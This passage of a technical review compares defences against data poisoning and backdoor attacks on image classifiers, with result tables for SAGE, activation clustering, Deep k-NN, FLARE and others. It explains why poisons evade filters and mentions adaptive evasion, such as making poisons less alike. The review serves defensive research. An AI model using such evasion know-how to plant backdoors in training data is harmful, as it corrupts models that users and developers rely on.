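For $p=10\%$ this is 1.81, which is easy to detect. For 20 poisons among 5,000 pictures, as in the checkerboard attack, it is 1.04. Ordinary differences between pictures, such as background colour, could easily produce more variation than that.

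Activation clustering divides the feature vectors of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned. Deep k-NN, a nearest-neighbour filter, compares each image's label with the most common label among the images closest to it in feature space. An image labelled as a speed-limit sign would be suspicious if the images around it were labelled as stop signs.

Borgnia and colleagues tested these filters and measured how often the attacks still succeeded:

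| Attack | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| Feature collision | 80% | 70% | 45% | not tested |
| Convex polytope | 95% | 90% | 75% | not tested |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 65% | 55% | not tested |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65% | 60% | 45% | not tested |
| Patch on a tenth of a class | 45.6% | 48.3% | 44.0% | not tested |

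The paper lists spectral signatures twice for gradient matching, with 95% both times, so one entry may belong to another defence. Most of these results come from 20 trials. The 90% without a filter comes from separate trials and is too close to 95% to show that filtering helped the attacker.

Activation clustering clearly weakened gradient matching, though the 95% confidence interval for the 30% result runs from 12% to 54%. In the patch trials, it lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 89.4% and barely affected the backdoor. If it removes the smaller cluster from every class, it discards many clean images, even from classes that contain no poison.

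Gradient matching may evade these filters because the victim network is trained from scratch. The poisons have correct labels, and training moves their features close to those of the rest of their class, as happened with the poisoned frog of Shafahi and colleagues. A filter that uses the trained network's features would then have little to distinguish the poisons from clean images.

Newer filters also failed against the checkerboard backdoor in tests by Yang and colleagues. PoisonSpot, which tracks how individual pictures influence training, flagged 5% of the poisons and 74% of the clean pictures. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between features, gave the poisoned class a score of 1.30, far below its threshold of about 7.39. Yang and colleagues were testing their own attack, however, and used only 20 poisons. Measuring curvature instead of features may not help, because poisons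 in the near-clone regime leave little trace in the curvature either.

### Filtering with a few verified examples

Other defences need a small set of pictures that the developer knows to be clean, and a mistake in this set can badly weaken them. Zeng and colleagues found that a detector that looks for unusual frequencies caught 99.95% of BadNets poisons when it had 100 clean pictures for reference, but only 3.11% when one of those 100 was poisoned.

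They also tried using outlier scores to choose a clean set automatically. One method reconstructed a typical picture of each class from the poisoned network, then measured how far each picture in the class was from it. Against Narcissus, every picture this method selected from the attacked class was poisoned. The reconstruction may have contained the trigger, which would make the poisoned pictures look the most typical. Their own method, META-SIFT, searches for a set of pictures such that a network trained on them does badly on the rest. They report that it can choose a completely clean set under a wide range of attacks.

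SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, uses verified poisons as well as verified clean pictures. The standard set on CIFAR-10 has 22 pictures: two clean ones from each class and two poisons from the class that the attacker altered. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between each training picture $i$ and each verified picture $j$. With $q_j=1$ for a verified poison and $q_j=0$ for a clean picture, the estimated probability that picture $i$ is poisoned is

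$$\hat q_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,q_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

SAGE removes the picture if this score is at least 0.5. The network learns a number $\tau$ during training that controls how much the closest matches count. If a picture is equally similar to all 20 clean examples, SAGE removes it only if its similarity to the two poisons is higher by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$. The paper gives two values of $\tau$ for what seems to be the same setting. The required difference is 0.18 for $\tau=13$ and 0.66 for $\tau=3.5$.

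The clean examples must cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead, the number of clean pictures that SAGE wrongly removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. If the examples include no speed-limit sign, a clean speed-limit sign may look most like the verified poisons, which are also speed-limit signs.

SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average against the three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, and removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. After the removal, feature collision and bullseye polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded in at most 5% of trials.

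The comparison with other defences is harder to interpret. These are the results for gradient matching at 16/255, where EPIC is a filter that drops pictures with isolated gradients during training:

| Defence | Pictures removed | Poisons among them | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
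| META-SIFT, used as a filter | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in the data, yet the attack almost stopped working. EPIC removed 20,174 images, but fewer poisons than the 202 or so that deleting the same number at random would have removed, given that 1% of the images were poisoned. Accuracy also fell by about 5 points even when a defence removed less than half a per cent of the data. Something besides the removal of poisons probably weakened the attack.

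The defended victims may have been trained differently, perhaps without flips and crops. The paper's description of their training doesn't mention augmentation, and their accuracy falls between the 87% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured for the same architecture without augmentation and the 95% they measured with it. Chen and colleagues found that poisons crafted for augmentation succeeded much less often against a victim trained without it. A lack of augmentation would therefore also help explain why attacks on Deep k-NN succeeded 90% of the time in the earlier trials and only 10% here. This is a guess, however, and Han and colleagues don't explain the loss of accuracy. SAGE did remove nearly all the poisons, so the low attack success against it is easier to attribute to filtering.

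The backdoor trials are more convincing, because all the victims used the same training recipe, with flips and crops, and SAGE cost them at most 2.4 points of accuracy. SPECTRE is a relative of spectral signatures that first evens out the ordinary variation between pictures, and FLARE looks for abnormal activations in every layer:

| Backdoor | No filter | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
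|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended picture | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, waves | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

FLARE stops the most attacks, but the models it defends classify only 46% to 55% of clean pictures correctly. SAGE keeps accuracy above 92% but leaves a backdoor that works 13% to 46% of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can retry with different pictures.

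On TinyImageNet, SAGE detected only half of the 250 bullseye polytope poisons. Attack success fell from 30% to 10%, but that is a difference of four trials out of 20 and could be due to chance.

The method also depends on someone finding the first two poisons. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert who never makes a mistake has to examine about 200 random pictures on average. The annotators, who caught at most 14% of poisons, would have to examine more than 1,400 and would wrongly flag about 130 clean pictures. Han and colleagues assume careful forensic work instead of quick inspection, but they did not test what happens if a poison gets into the verified clean set or if the attacker adapts to the defense. An adaptive attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that two verified examples would reveal little about the rest, though this might also weaken the attack.

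### Whether augmentation helps the inspector

The only direct evidence is Granziol's images of the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. Without augmentation, they showed a noisy copy of the trigger in its true position. With crops and flips, the trigger still appeared once there was enough poison, but sometimes in the wrong place. A program that checked one fixed position might miss it, though a person could still recognise its shape. Granziol shows a few examples and does not measure how often augmentation would cause a detector to fail.

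Augmentation should make little difference to human inspection as long as people look at the stored files. Looking at training batches instead could only make poisoned images harder to spot, because cropping and mixing images can hide a visible patch.

Augmentation's effect on filters is conjecture, since neither Borgnia and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report a comparison of the same filter with and without augmentation. In the variance example, 10% of a class is poisons 3 units from the rest. If a poison's pattern survives in only a quarter of random crops and the other crops look like clean pictures, a developer who saves one feature vector per picture during training would find intact poisons in only 2.5% of the class. The extra variance would fall from 0.81 to 0.22, and spectral signatures could easily miss it.

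Recomputing the features from the stored files would avoid this problem. But if the pattern was usually broken during training, the network may also respond less to the intact pattern, and the poisons would then no longer lie 3 units away.

Augmentation could also provide a new test for poisoned images. A network trained on crops should compute similar features for a clean image and a slightly shifted copy. If the image contains a fragile poison, the features might differ greatly because the shift breaks the poison's pattern, so a large difference would be suspicious. Poisons crafted using random transformations would probably pass this test, so it would mostly catch those that flips and crops already make harmless.
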